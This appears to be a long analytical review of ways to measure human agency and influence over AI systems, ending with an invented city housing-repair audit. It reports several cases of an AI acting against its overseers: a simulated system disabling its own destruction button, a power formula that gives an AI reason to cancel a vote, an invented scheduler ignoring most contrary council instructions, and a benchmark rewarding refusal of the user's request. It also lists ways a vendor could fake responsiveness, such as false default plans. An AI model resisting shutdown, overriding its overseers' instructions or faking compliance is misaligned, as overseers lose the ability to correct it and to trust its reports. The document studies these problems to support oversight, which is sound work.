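Four of the metrics describe conditions that affect agency but don't measure agency itself: complex laws, persuasive AI systems, relationships with AI, and changes in how culture spreads. For example, a complex statute may be easy to use with a good lawyer, and a persuasive system has little effect on people who never encounter it. Monitoring how deployed systems influence their users comes closer to measuring agency, since it could show whether people still act on their own values, which Alkire calls autonomy.

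Only the last political metric, the effectiveness of democratic mechanisms, concerns whether a population's choices change what a system does. This is effective power, but Kulveit and colleagues describe the metric in a single phrase and give no method for measuring it.

### Scoring how an assistant treats its user

Later researchers have mostly studied things that are smaller and easier to measure than whole societies. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how 25 AI models respond to users in situations that involve human agency, which it defines as a person's capacity to deliberately shape their own future through action.

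For each of six behaviours, an AI model wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users. The researchers kept the 2,000 that scored best in an automated quality check, sorted them into 500 clusters and used the most central message from each. A second AI model marked the assistants' replies, starting at ten points and deducting some for each listed fault. The scores below are averages across all 25 models, the newest from 2025.

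| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding value manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long message | 39.6% |
| Deferring important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encouraging learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
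| Maintaining social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |
| Asking clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |

The test of value manipulation comes close to testing Pettit's condition of content-independence. An assistant does well if it helps the user act on the unusual value and doesn't steer her towards the money. Testing the condition fully would require sending the assistant the same decision from two users with opposite values and checking that each got equally good help.

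The test of important decisions favours direct control instead. The user says she will act on the answer and gives reasons, such as stress, for wanting the assistant to choose, but the assistant scores well by leaving the choice to her. Sturgeon and colleagues assume that people should not rely on today's assistants for such decisions after a single exchange. That is a sensible precaution, but it means an assistant can score highly for refusing what the user asked for.

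An average across the six behaviours would hide large differences. Anthropic's models scored 59.5 per cent on deferring decisions and 25.1 per cent on value manipulation, while xAI's scored 17.8 per cent and 52.0 per cent. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage using the benchmark as a leaderboard or a target.

People also disagree about what supports agency. When 468 people rated 900 of the replies, each rater's agreement with the mean of the other raters averaged only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. The AI marker's agreement with the human mean was 0.58, so it was closer to the typical view than most people were, but this doesn't prove that the typical view is right.

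The benchmark records how an assistant talks to one imaginary user in one exchange. It can't show whether real users gain any control over their lives, or whether they can change the assistant. On social boundaries, for instance, three versions of Claude 3.5 scored around 90 per cent, while the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7 per cent. The benchmark detected a large change in how the company's models treat people, but it doesn't measure whether users wanted it or had any say in it.

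### Asking workers what to hand over

For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao, Zope and colleagues surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. They asked workers about their own jobs, covering 844 tasks that people can do on a computer. Their Human Agency Scale runs from H1, where an AI system does the whole task alone, to H5, where the system can't function without continuous human involvement. In 45.2 per cent of the occupations, workers most often chose H3, an equal partnership.

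The scale measures direct control because it records how much people take part, not who decides. A worker whose manager makes her correct an AI system's drafts all day could be at H4, while a colleague who chose to hand over his filing, and can take it back, is at H1. Shao and colleagues say that higher levels are not inherently better.

Another problem is that Shao and colleagues report the answers as the level of involvement workers want, but they asked how much collaboration would be needed "to complete this task effectively". A credit analyst might say a great deal because she expects the system to misread company accounts, even though she would rather not review accounts at all.

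In a separate question, workers rated how much they would want an AI system to do each task for them if it could do it completely. The average rating was above the midpoint for 46.1 per cent of tasks. To learn whether workers have effective power, researchers would have to find out whether those wishes were followed.

Shao and colleagues partly do this by comparing the answers with what companies are building. They matched start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks their products address, and 41.0 per cent of the matches were with tasks that workers had little desire to automate. Whether this shows that builders ignore workers depends on how many such tasks there are. More than half of all tasks scored at or below the midpoint. If that was the dividing line, start-ups choosing at random would pick such tasks more than half the time, and 41 per cent would be slightly better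 than chance.

Even a perfect match would not prove that workers had any influence. Workers may want to be rid of repetitive tasks, and investors may back products for them because those tasks are the easiest to automate. A researcher would need to find a group of workers who changed their minds and see whether employers then changed what they deployed.

### What happened in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude over one week in December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. For example, someone who cares about a local forest might ask Claude to write her comment on a plan to clear it, and then submit a draft that misstates her position.

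The study describes its concept as concerning "outcomes, not capacities", so in Sen's terms it is about achievement, not freedom. The concept also deliberately excludes effective power. A person who values close friendships and does everything she can to build them still counts as empowered if her friends move away, as does a prisoner who understands her situation and acts on her own values. The study therefore measures something close to Alkire's autonomy and nothing like her "ability".

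Transcripts rarely show a person's values, so the researchers mainly looked for the potential for disempowerment rather than disempowerment itself. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a more powerful one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than 0.01 per cent. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software.

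Signs of actual harm were less common, at 0.048 per cent of conversations for beliefs and 0.018 per cent for actions. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and then came back to say things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret following advice never tell the assistant.

Claude models did the rating, and two of the paper's four authors work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95 per cent of the models' ratings were within one level of human ratings. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a rating of "moderate" counts as agreement even if a person would have said "mild". The researchers also warn against treating the rates as precise.

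#### Users liked many of the conversations that worried the researchers

Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average, for beliefs, value judgements and actions alike. Approval was above average even where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. It was below average where there were signs that users had acted or judged against their own values, probably because many of those users said they regretted it.

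The comparison is limited because only some users leave ratings, they rate a whole conversation, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Still, it is a clear reason not to use satisfaction as a stand-in for agency, as were the weak and sometimes negative correlations in Chad. A company that tracked only approval ratings could see them rise while its assistant misled more people.

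Ratings also let users influence the assistant, because developers use human feedback in training. If Anthropic followed the ratings closely, Claude's users would have some effective power over it as a group, and Claude might validate more of their false beliefs. A population's power over a system can therefore conflict with the autonomy of its members, which is a reason to measure the two separately.

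The study doesn't show how much ratings have changed Claude. It does include a related test of a preference model, which predicts the replies people will prefer and is used to train assistants. On 360 invented prompts, the preference model neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering replies.

### Counting the goals a person could reach

The measure closest to Sen's idea of freedom comes from mathematics and not from a survey. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that AI systems should aim to increase people's power, and define a number for them to increase. An AI system would first list the goals that a person might have. For each goal, it would estimate the probability that she would reach it if she wanted to, given her own limitations and what everyone else, including the system, would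 do. Her power is then:

Power = log₂(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + ...)

Each p is the probability of reaching one goal. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to goals that can be reached reliably, and the logarithm expresses the result in bits, where one bit is a free choice between two certain outcomes. Someone who could have any of four outcomes for certain would have two bits. If she had only a 50% chance of reaching each one, she would have log₂(4 × ¼), or zero bits.

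The four tenants with warm flats illustrate this. Suppose each might want her flat warm in either the morning or the evening, and there is a one-in-ten chance that the kindly landlord will stop listening and heat the building only in the morning.

| Arrangement | Chance of a warm morning if she wants one | Chance of a warm evening if she wants one | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own choice | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |
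| Faithful proxy | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Kindly master | 1 | 0.9 | 0.86 bits |
| Provider that would have done the same anyway | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |

The measure reflects effective power rather than direct control, since the tenant with a faithful caretaker scores as high as the one with her own thermostat. It also reflects content-independence, since the heating company's customer scores zero even though her flat is warm when she wants it to be.

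The measure reflects favour-independence only partly. If the landlord were certain to stay kind, his tenant would score a full bit, but Pettit would object that the landlord could still stop being kind. Heitzig and Potham mention a possible fix in which the AI system assumes a small chance that it will start trying to minimise people's power. Anyone who depended heavily on the system would then score lower.

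A goal in this scheme can be any state of the world, so a shelter volunteer's wish that the guests have enough to eat counts as much as a wish about her own life. That is an advantage over most surveys, but the scheme gives all goals the same weight and has no equivalent of Sen's "reason to value". A shopper who can choose among sixteen washing powders gets four bits, while a patient who can accept or refuse an operation gets one.

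#### Why the formula undervalues a vote

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a similar formula from axioms and names Sen's capability approach as an inspiration. Its first axiom for combining people's scores is that a society's power depends only on the power of each individual in it. This axiom causes problems when people make decisions together.

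Suppose 10,001 residents vote on whether to continue spraying against malaria. To measure one resident's power, the formula averages over all the goals that the other 10,000 might have, so they are equally likely to lean either way. She then gets the result she wants about 50.4 per cent of the time, whether she wants spraying to continue or stop. Her power over the decision is log₂(0.504² + 0.504²), or about −0.98 bits.

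Now suppose an AI system sprays regardless of what anyone wants. A resident is certain to get her way if she wants spraying and has no chance if she doesn't, so her power is log₂(1 + 0), or zero. The formula gives each resident less power with a vote than without one, because it penalises uncertainty. All else being equal, an AI system trying to maximise the total would have a reason to cancel the vote. If nearly everyone were known to want spraying, the vote would also score about zero, no better than having no vote.

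In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham suggest measuring what groups can achieve as well as what individuals can, which would solve this problem. The residents together could get either result by voting, so they would have one bit of collective power, compared with none under the decree. The paper doesn't develop the idea further.

The way the formula combines individual scores is more promising. In the 2025 version, if a person who has one bit loses it, no gain to someone who already has at least one bit can make up for the loss. UNDP's gender indices have no such protection. But the formula's protection applies only between people, so one person's loss of a say over her medical care could still be offset by a wider choice of washing powders.

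No one has yet calculated these scores for real people. Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a simulated grid with one robot and one person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way, although it had no information about where the person wanted to go. The 2026 paper analyses small invented situations. In one of them, the AI system usually lets people pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because destroying it would permanently deprive them of its help. So people could have a high power score and still be unable to get rid of the system that calculates it.

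### Which cells are empty

The table sorts these measures by what they record. The first column of results covers individuals, and the second covers societies or groups acting together.

| What the measure records | One person | A population |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-being achievement** | Users' ratings of Claude conversations (satisfaction only) | Distribution of wealth (a means to well-being) |
| **Well-being freedom** | Empty | Empty |
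| **Agency achievement: direct control** | Human Agency Scale (Shao and colleagues) | Labour's and AI's shares of GDP; corporate decisions by AI; unsupervised AI spending; human-made content; AI's role in law, policy and security (Kulveit and colleagues) |
| **Agency achievement: acting on one's own values** | Six assistant behaviours (Sturgeon and colleagues); disempowerment in conversations (Sharma and colleagues); monitoring of influence on users (Kulveit and colleagues) | Empty |
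| **Agency achievement: results followed people's choices** | Empty | Effectiveness of democratic mechanisms (Kulveit and colleagues; no method); workers' wishes compared with start-ups' products (Shao and colleagues; no test of cause) |
| **Agency freedom: results would follow whatever people chose** | Bits of power (Heitzig and Potham; simulations only) | Empty |

Some placements are approximate. *HumanAgencyBench*, for instance, scores the assistant's behaviour, not what the user achieves. The empty cells for well-being freedom matter least, because these researchers set out to study influence and other statistics cover living conditions. The empty cell for whether an individual's choices had results is more surprising, because filling it would take only a record of what someone asked an AI system to change and whether it changed.

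Most measures in the table record who does the work or how an assistant treats one user, and few record whether a population's choices change what a system does. Seven of the thirteen metrics in *Gradual Disempowerment* are of the first two types. So are the three newer measures with results from real people or real AI models, which are the Human Agency Scale, *HumanAgencyBench* and the study of Claude conversations. The exceptions are the formula for bits of power, which measures effective power but only for individuals in simulations, and the two incomplete entries for populations whose choices had results.

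The last cell in the table has a definition but no data. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes meaningful agency as people's practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape the objectives of AI activity, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements. This is a form of effective power because it doesn't require anyone to supervise every action. The paper keeps agency, survival and the capacities that sustain civilisation separate instead of combining them into a total, because a population could be healthy and prosperous but permanently disempowered.

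They represent agency by a number from 0 to 1 but say that the scale is not calibrated, and they do not specify how influence is distributed among people. A society in which a thousand executives direct every AI system could therefore get the same number as one in which every adult has a small but real say. UNDP's figure for how many people feel they have little influence on their government does come from surveying the population, but it measures beliefs about governments rather than people's ability to change things in an AI-run system.

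## Adapting the separation to AI-run systems, with a worked example

Sen and Pettit wrote about people who depend on other people. When a city hands a service to an AI system, the influence at stake belongs to thousands of residents collectively, and the system may help to form the wishes it is meant to follow. Recording influence separately from outcomes therefore requires adapting Sen's and Pettit's ideas to these conditions.

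### Individual freedom and group power

Each of Sen's four quantities describes one person, but tenants who can't individually change the order of repairs may easily be able to change it together. Scoring each person separately would miss this, as it would with the vote on malaria spraying.

In 2002, the sociologist Peter Evans called such shared powers "collective capabilities" and argued that if people can't mobilise together, elections "too easily become a hollow farce". Ibrahim's *From Individual to Collective Capabilities* (2006) applied the idea to self-help groups among poor people. In *Collectivity in the Capability Approach*, a 2013 issue of the capability researchers' bulletin Maitreyee, she defines collective capabilities as those people gain by acting together and could not have alone.

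*Groups and capabilities* (Stewart, 2004) describes people who collect recyclable waste in the cities of Asia and Latin America. Studies found that they received about 6 per cent of the price that industry paid to middlemen. In Medellín, Colombia, a cooperative of collectors had almost 1,000 members by the mid-1990s, who earned one and a half times the minimum wage. Groups can also lose their power suddenly. A farmers' federation in Thailand that campaigned for land rights collapsed after assassins killed 21 of its leading members.

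According to Ibrahim, Sen prefers to speak of "socially dependent individual capabilities" rather than collective capabilities, and would call a capability collective only if it concerned humanity at large, as a drastic fall in child mortality does. He also points out that some groups repress people. Alkire objects that analysts who credit a group with a capability assume that every member values it. This could easily be false of tenants, since an association run by a few long-standing residents might win everything it asks for while newer tenants get nothing they want.

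Robeyns offers a solution in LibreTexts' *Collective capabilities*, treating collective capabilities as personal capabilities that people can secure only if a group acts. Someone learning a language needs a teacher or at least some books, but no group has to act on her behalf. Women without the vote had to win it through a movement, and each woman could then use it herself. On this account, freedom still matters because of what it does for individual people, which was Sen's main concern.

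For an AI-run service, researchers should therefore test whether it responds to residents acting together, and report the results separately for each group of residents. Stewart's figures for Northern Ireland show why separate results are necessary. Catholics made up roughly 40 per cent of the population but only 8 per cent of the police force, and a single figure for the public's share of power would have hidden this gap.

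In her 2004 paper, Stewart calculates a group's capabilities as the average of its members'. An average is fine for comparing the schooling or incomes of two communities, but not for measuring what tenants can only do together. Ibrahim cites a later article by Stewart for the view that group capabilities are more than a sum or average.

Garza-Vázquez (2022), in *Collective Agency Freedom as the Engine of a Common Good Dynamic*, divides collective agency into the freedom to imagine things together, to organise around shared goals and to achieve them. He contrasts women voting in an election, who may all want different things, with the suffragists, who agreed on a goal and organised to reach it. Counting the instructions that a service carried out measures only the third freedom. If tenants have nowhere to meet and can't find out what tenants on other estates want, few of their wishes will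 become instructions. Researchers should therefore also record how many instructions began with tenants.

### A system that means well

An AI system might work out what tenants want from their complaints and past requests, and then do it. This could meet Sen's definition of effective power even if nobody could correct the system or switch it off. But the company that supplies the system could change it overnight, and a council that could neither prevent nor undo the change would depend on the company's goodwill. This would be so even if the system itself was well designed and had no moods, so that its help was nothing like the favour of a capricious master.

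Measures of influence therefore need both content-independence and favour-independence. Pettit says that both conditions come in degrees, depending on how easily a person can reach each option and how hard it would be for others to impose their will. He leaves the cutoff to judgement, but an evaluator can avoid choosing a cutoff by reporting how often a system follows people's wishes and how long those people would need to replace it.

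A system can refuse an instruction without reducing human influence. Pettit notes that a person can have different preferences for different versions of a choice, for instance when other people are affected. Suppose a council has ruled that nobody may postpone a gas safety check, and later issues an instruction that would postpone some. If the system doesn't carry out that instruction, the outcome still follows the council's own rule. An evaluator can leave such cases out if the council made the rule and could repeal it.

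### Goals that the system has helped to shape

Suppose a city's repair app tells every tenant that speed matters most in a repair, and after two years most tenants say the same. The service will appear to follow their wishes closely, although it helped create them. Evans calls centralised power over "the cultural flows that shape preferences" a subtle form of "unfreedom".

Looking for uninfluenced preferences cannot solve this problem. As Stewart points out, families, schools, the media and political leaders shape everyone's choices, including those of whoever judges which influences are good. Adaptive preferences raise this difficulty in any survey, but here the service being evaluated may be a new source of influence on the answers.

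Researchers can still measure how much the app changes people's answers. For example, they could ask a randomly chosen half of the tenants for their priorities before the app shows its suggestions, and ask the other half afterwards. If 40 per cent of the first group and 55 per cent of the second put speed first, the suggestions raised that share by 15 percentage points.

The immediate effect of advice may be small. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. But one laboratory session can't show the effect of years of suggestions. The city could also compare long-standing users of the app with tenants who have just moved in, although the two groups may differ in other ways.

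### Handing over control on purpose

People may be glad to stop managing something. Garza-Vázquez imagines a community that decides to transfer a natural resource it has managed in common to a private company or a central authority, so that its members can concentrate on other goals. Another community might lose the same resource to the same company without being asked. Both communities would score zero on a measure of direct control.

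To tell them apart, a researcher has to look at how the transfer happened and whether the community could undo it. The first community made the decision together. If it can take the resource back when the results stop suiting it, it still has what Pettit calls virtual control, like the café owner with her standing order for bread. But if it has sold the land and dissolved its committee, its earlier vote gives it no power now.

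An influence measure for an AI-run service therefore needs a record of who agreed to the handover and a test of whether people can reverse it. Consent can also go out of date. Ten years after a vote to automate repairs, many tenants will be people who moved in after the vote, so a city should ask its tenants again from time to time.

### Feeling influential without being so

An app that answers every complaint politely within seconds could convince tenants that they influence the service, even if their complaints never change anything. A survey of tenants would then be a poor measure of their influence. But *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) helps explain why their beliefs still matter. People respond to a situation as they understand it, and this can make a false belief come true. If enough customers wrongly believe that a bank is about to fail, they will withdraw their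 money and cause it to fail.

Tenants who wrongly believe that nobody listens may stop making requests, leaving councillors with none to act on, while those who wrongly think they have influence have little reason to organise. Researchers should therefore ask people how much influence they think they have and compare the answers with a record of what happened.

Jedlička mainly criticises the literature on gradual disempowerment, including the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He objects that its scenarios show society sliding into catastrophe without meaningful opposition, when history suggests that people would organise and resist. Measuring influence would still matter if he is right, because people have to notice a loss before they can resist it, and a loss of influence is easy to miss when services are improving. He also doesn't show that resistance would succeed. A record of influence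 would let people check whether protests had changed anything.

### How often officials overrule algorithms

Public agencies have used algorithms to advise their staff for years, and researchers have studied what happens when staff disagree with the advice. In most of these uses, a person still makes the final decision. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) states that the law requires this in the European Union and the United States.

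*Man and machine* reports a study in which judges followed a risk-assessment tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time. This figure doesn't measure how much the tool influenced them, because judges who agreed with a recommendation might have made the same decision without it. The judges' rate of wrong decisions about who would reoffend did not differ significantly from that of a comparison group. Judges may also overrule a tool more readily for some defendants than for others. In sentencing research that the review cites, the defendant's age, race, employment and marital status all predicted whether the judge would depart from the advice.

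#### More human influence, worse results

Rambjer studied Sweden's public employment service, where an algorithm predicts how likely each jobseeker is to find work and recommends extra help for those at most risk of long-term unemployment. Caseworkers may override the recommendation. Jobseekers book a time slot, and the service assigns them a caseworker nearly at random. Rambjer used this near-random assignment and the algorithm's recommendation for each person to estimate what would have happened in 2022 if every caseworker had followed the recommendations.

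The service aims to help the people who need it most, so those it leaves to search on their own should be the ones who find work easily. Among those left to search on their own, the employment rate was 1.3 percentage points lower under the caseworkers' decisions than it would have been under the algorithm's, and only 20 per cent of caseworkers did better than the algorithm on this measure. Caseworkers' departures from the algorithm's advice also reduced employment overall.

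The caseworkers had some skill at predicting who would find work. They had to record a reason when they departed from certain recommendations, and when the reason was that the jobseeker would probably find work anyway, they did better than chance. Rambjer concludes that they were partly pursuing other aims. For instance, the algorithm recommended help for immigrants more often than their chances of finding work justified, and caseworkers reduced this bias by giving more places to natives. Natives' employment then fell, while immigrants' employment did not change.

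A government that measured only outcomes would have reason to take the decision away from these caseworkers. It might be right to do so, but it would also remove the people who could object to the bias. If it measured only how often people overrule the algorithm, it would miss the harm to jobseekers.

#### A right to overrule can mean very different things

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of discussions among caseworkers in one American county. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low risk scores but disregarded those in the middle. They did not object in principle to using the algorithm, but they were unlikely to change a decision to match a score, explaining that the algorithm relied too heavily on past records and took no account of context.

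Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, found a different response in a field experiment at public employment agencies. They gave caseworkers predictions of how long each jobseeker would be out of work, to get them to do more for those at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers changed their beliefs and behaviour, but not in the way the researchers intended.

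So the rule that a person has the final say shows little about how much that person's judgement affects the result, and each service has to measure that effect for itself. The rule shows even less about how much influence the public has. A caseworker who overrules an algorithm may be acting on a jobseeker's wishes or against them, and none of these figures shows how often a jobseeker or defendant got a decision changed. To find out, an agency would have to record who appealed, what they asked for, how long they waited and what happened.

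### A city's housing repairs: an invented example

The city in this example and all its figures are invented. The city owns 12,000 flats. A team of municipal schedulers used to decide which repairs to do first, but an AI system supplied by a company now does. Tenants report faults through an app, and the system ranks the jobs, orders parts and books the workers. The elected council can still issue instructions.

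The council issued 20 instructions in the last year before automation and 20 in the first year after it. In each year, ten matched what the schedulers or the system would have done anyway, such as mending boilers first in winter. The other ten went against the default. In one of these, the council told the service to do all the repairs in a tower block on the same day so that tenants would miss only one day of work, although doing them in order of urgency was cheaper.

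| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome panel** | | |
| Repairs done on time | 70% | 92% |
| **Influence panel** | | |
| Instructions carried out: matching the default | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Instructions carried out: contrary to the default | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| All instructions carried out | 90% | 60% |
| Time tenants would need to replace whoever schedules repairs | 9 weeks | 16 weeks |
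| Tenants who think the service would change if most of them wanted it to | 40% | 65% |

The service has clearly improved for a tenant with a broken boiler. But when the council's instruction differed from the default, the system followed it only 20 per cent of the time. The overall rate was 60 per cent because half of the instructions matched the default, so even a system that ignored the council completely would have scored 50 per cent. A council officer who saw only the overall rate might conclude that the system does most of what the council asks.

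#### Measuring the effect of an instruction

The two rows of instructions can be combined into one measure of influence. Suppose that each instruction concerned a choice between two options, and that the default happened whenever the service didn't carry out a contrary instruction. Then:

Influence = (how often the default happened when the council asked for it) − (how often it happened when the council asked for the alternative)

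Before automation, the difference was 90% − 10%, or 80 percentage points. Afterwards it was 100% − 80%, or 20 points. A service that always obeyed would score 100, and one that ignored the council would score zero even if it did everything the council happened to like. The score therefore tests Pettit's content-independence for the council as a whole.

To classify the instructions, an auditor has to know what the service would have done without them. The system could store its plan for each month before it receives the council's instructions, which would give the auditor a baseline like the recommendations to caseworkers that Rambjer could see. For the year before automation, the auditor could use the schedulers' draft work plans, though these would be less exact.

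The fall from nine successes to two is probably real, even with only ten contrary instructions a year. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap that wide about once in 180 comparisons. The size of the fall is less certain, because two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6 to 51 per cent.

The auditor should also examine the eight instructions that failed. If three of them would have broken the council's own safety rules, excluding those three would make the rate two out of seven, or 29 per cent. The auditor would have to apply the same test to the earlier year. The company should record a reason for every refusal, as the Swedish caseworkers did for certain departures from the algorithm's advice.

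Some of the remaining five may have been bad ideas. The city could find out by carrying out a contrary instruction first in half of the estates, chosen at random, and comparing repairs there with repairs elsewhere. It could then see whether the council's influence leads to more late repairs, and how many.

#### Whose instructions were they?

These figures measure the council's influence over the system, which is only part of the tenants' influence. If councillors thought of all ten contrary instructions themselves, the tenants might have had no say even before automation. The city should record which instructions began with a tenants' association or a petition, and from which estate. If both successful instructions came from the estate with the best-connected residents, the 20 per cent would measure that estate's influence rather than the influence of tenants across the city.

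Appeals by individual tenants need the same split. Suppose 100 tenants appeal against the date or type of a repair and 70 get what they asked for. If the system had already planned 60 of those changes when the appeals arrived, the appeals could have made a difference only in the other 40 cases, and they did so in ten. The success rate is then 25 per cent rather than 70 per cent. The number of appeals is hard to interpret alone, since it could be low because tenants are content or because they can't find the form.

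#### Testing whether tenants could take the service back

The council's contract lets it end the arrangement with 30 days' notice, but this clause would be of little use if nobody else could schedule the repairs. The council therefore runs a drill in which its own staff take over the work in one district. They need 11 weeks, because most of the former schedulers have left and the company stores the repair records in its own format. In the first month after the takeover, only 58 per cent of repairs are on time.

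The tenants would also need three weeks to collect enough signatures to force a council vote, and the council would need two more to hold it. Adding the 11 weeks for the handover brings the total to 16. Before automation, the council could have replaced its head of repairs within four weeks of the same petition and vote, for a total of nine.

The tenants can still withdraw their mandate, so they have not lost all control. But withdrawing it now takes longer and would mean many late repairs for them, which weakens any threat to leave. The city should repeat the drill every year, because the number of people who know how to schedule repairs may keep falling.

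#### The residents' survey

Interviewers ask 500 tenants, "If most tenants wanted repairs done in a different order, would the service change?" The share who say yes rises from 40 to 65 per cent, while the council's influence falls from 80 points to 20. The app replies so quickly that tenants may think the service takes their views into account. To check this, interviewers should also ask what happened the last time a tenant wanted a change.

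Tenants should help choose the questions, because they may care about things an official would not think of, such as whether the same plumber comes back. *Rethinking the Loop* (2025), a report by the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub on human oversight of algorithms in public benefits, drew on a workshop that included people who receive benefits as well as officials and technical experts.

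### How people could game the figures

The company wants the city to renew its contract, and councillors want to be re-elected, so both have reasons to make the figures look good. The table lists ways they could do this and the signs an auditor could look for.

| Indicator | How someone could game it | What would give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs done on time | The company marks jobs as finished too early, or reclassifies urgent faults as routine ones with later deadlines | Tenants report the same fault again; the share of urgent faults drops suddenly |
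| Contrary instructions carried out | The company stores a false default plan, so that it can appear to give way | The stored plan differs from what the system does in districts with no instructions |
| | The system carries out only the cheap instructions | The number of flats affected by each successful instruction falls |
| Successful appeals | The system first gives tenants a bad date, then grants a better one when they appeal | More tenants appeal, and those who don't wait longer than before |
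| Reversal test | The company lends experienced staff for the drill, or the council picks an easy district | Results are much worse when an auditor draws the district by lot and gives no warning |
| Residents' survey | The app asks for opinions only after a successful repair | Independent interviewers get less favourable answers |

The council can also distort the record without intending to. After a year in which eight contrary instructions failed, councillors may issue fewer of them. Suppose that in the second year they issue 15 instructions that match the default and five that don't, and the system again carries out all of the matching instructions and a fifth of the contrary ones. The overall rate rises from 60 to 80 per cent, or 16 of 20 instructions, although the system is no more responsive. An auditor would see that the number of contrary instructions had halved, and could check the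 minutes of tenants' meetings for requests that councillors never passed on.

The city can draw lots for some small decisions to avoid relying on councillors' choices or on the company's account of its default. Several times a year, the council could pick two options it considers equally good, such as which of two stairwells to paint first, and instruct the system to follow the result of a draw. A system that obeyed the instructions would always match the draw, while one that ignored them would match it about half the time. But the council can only do this when it doesn't mind which option wins, so a system could pass every test and still disregard the council on damp, rents or evictions.
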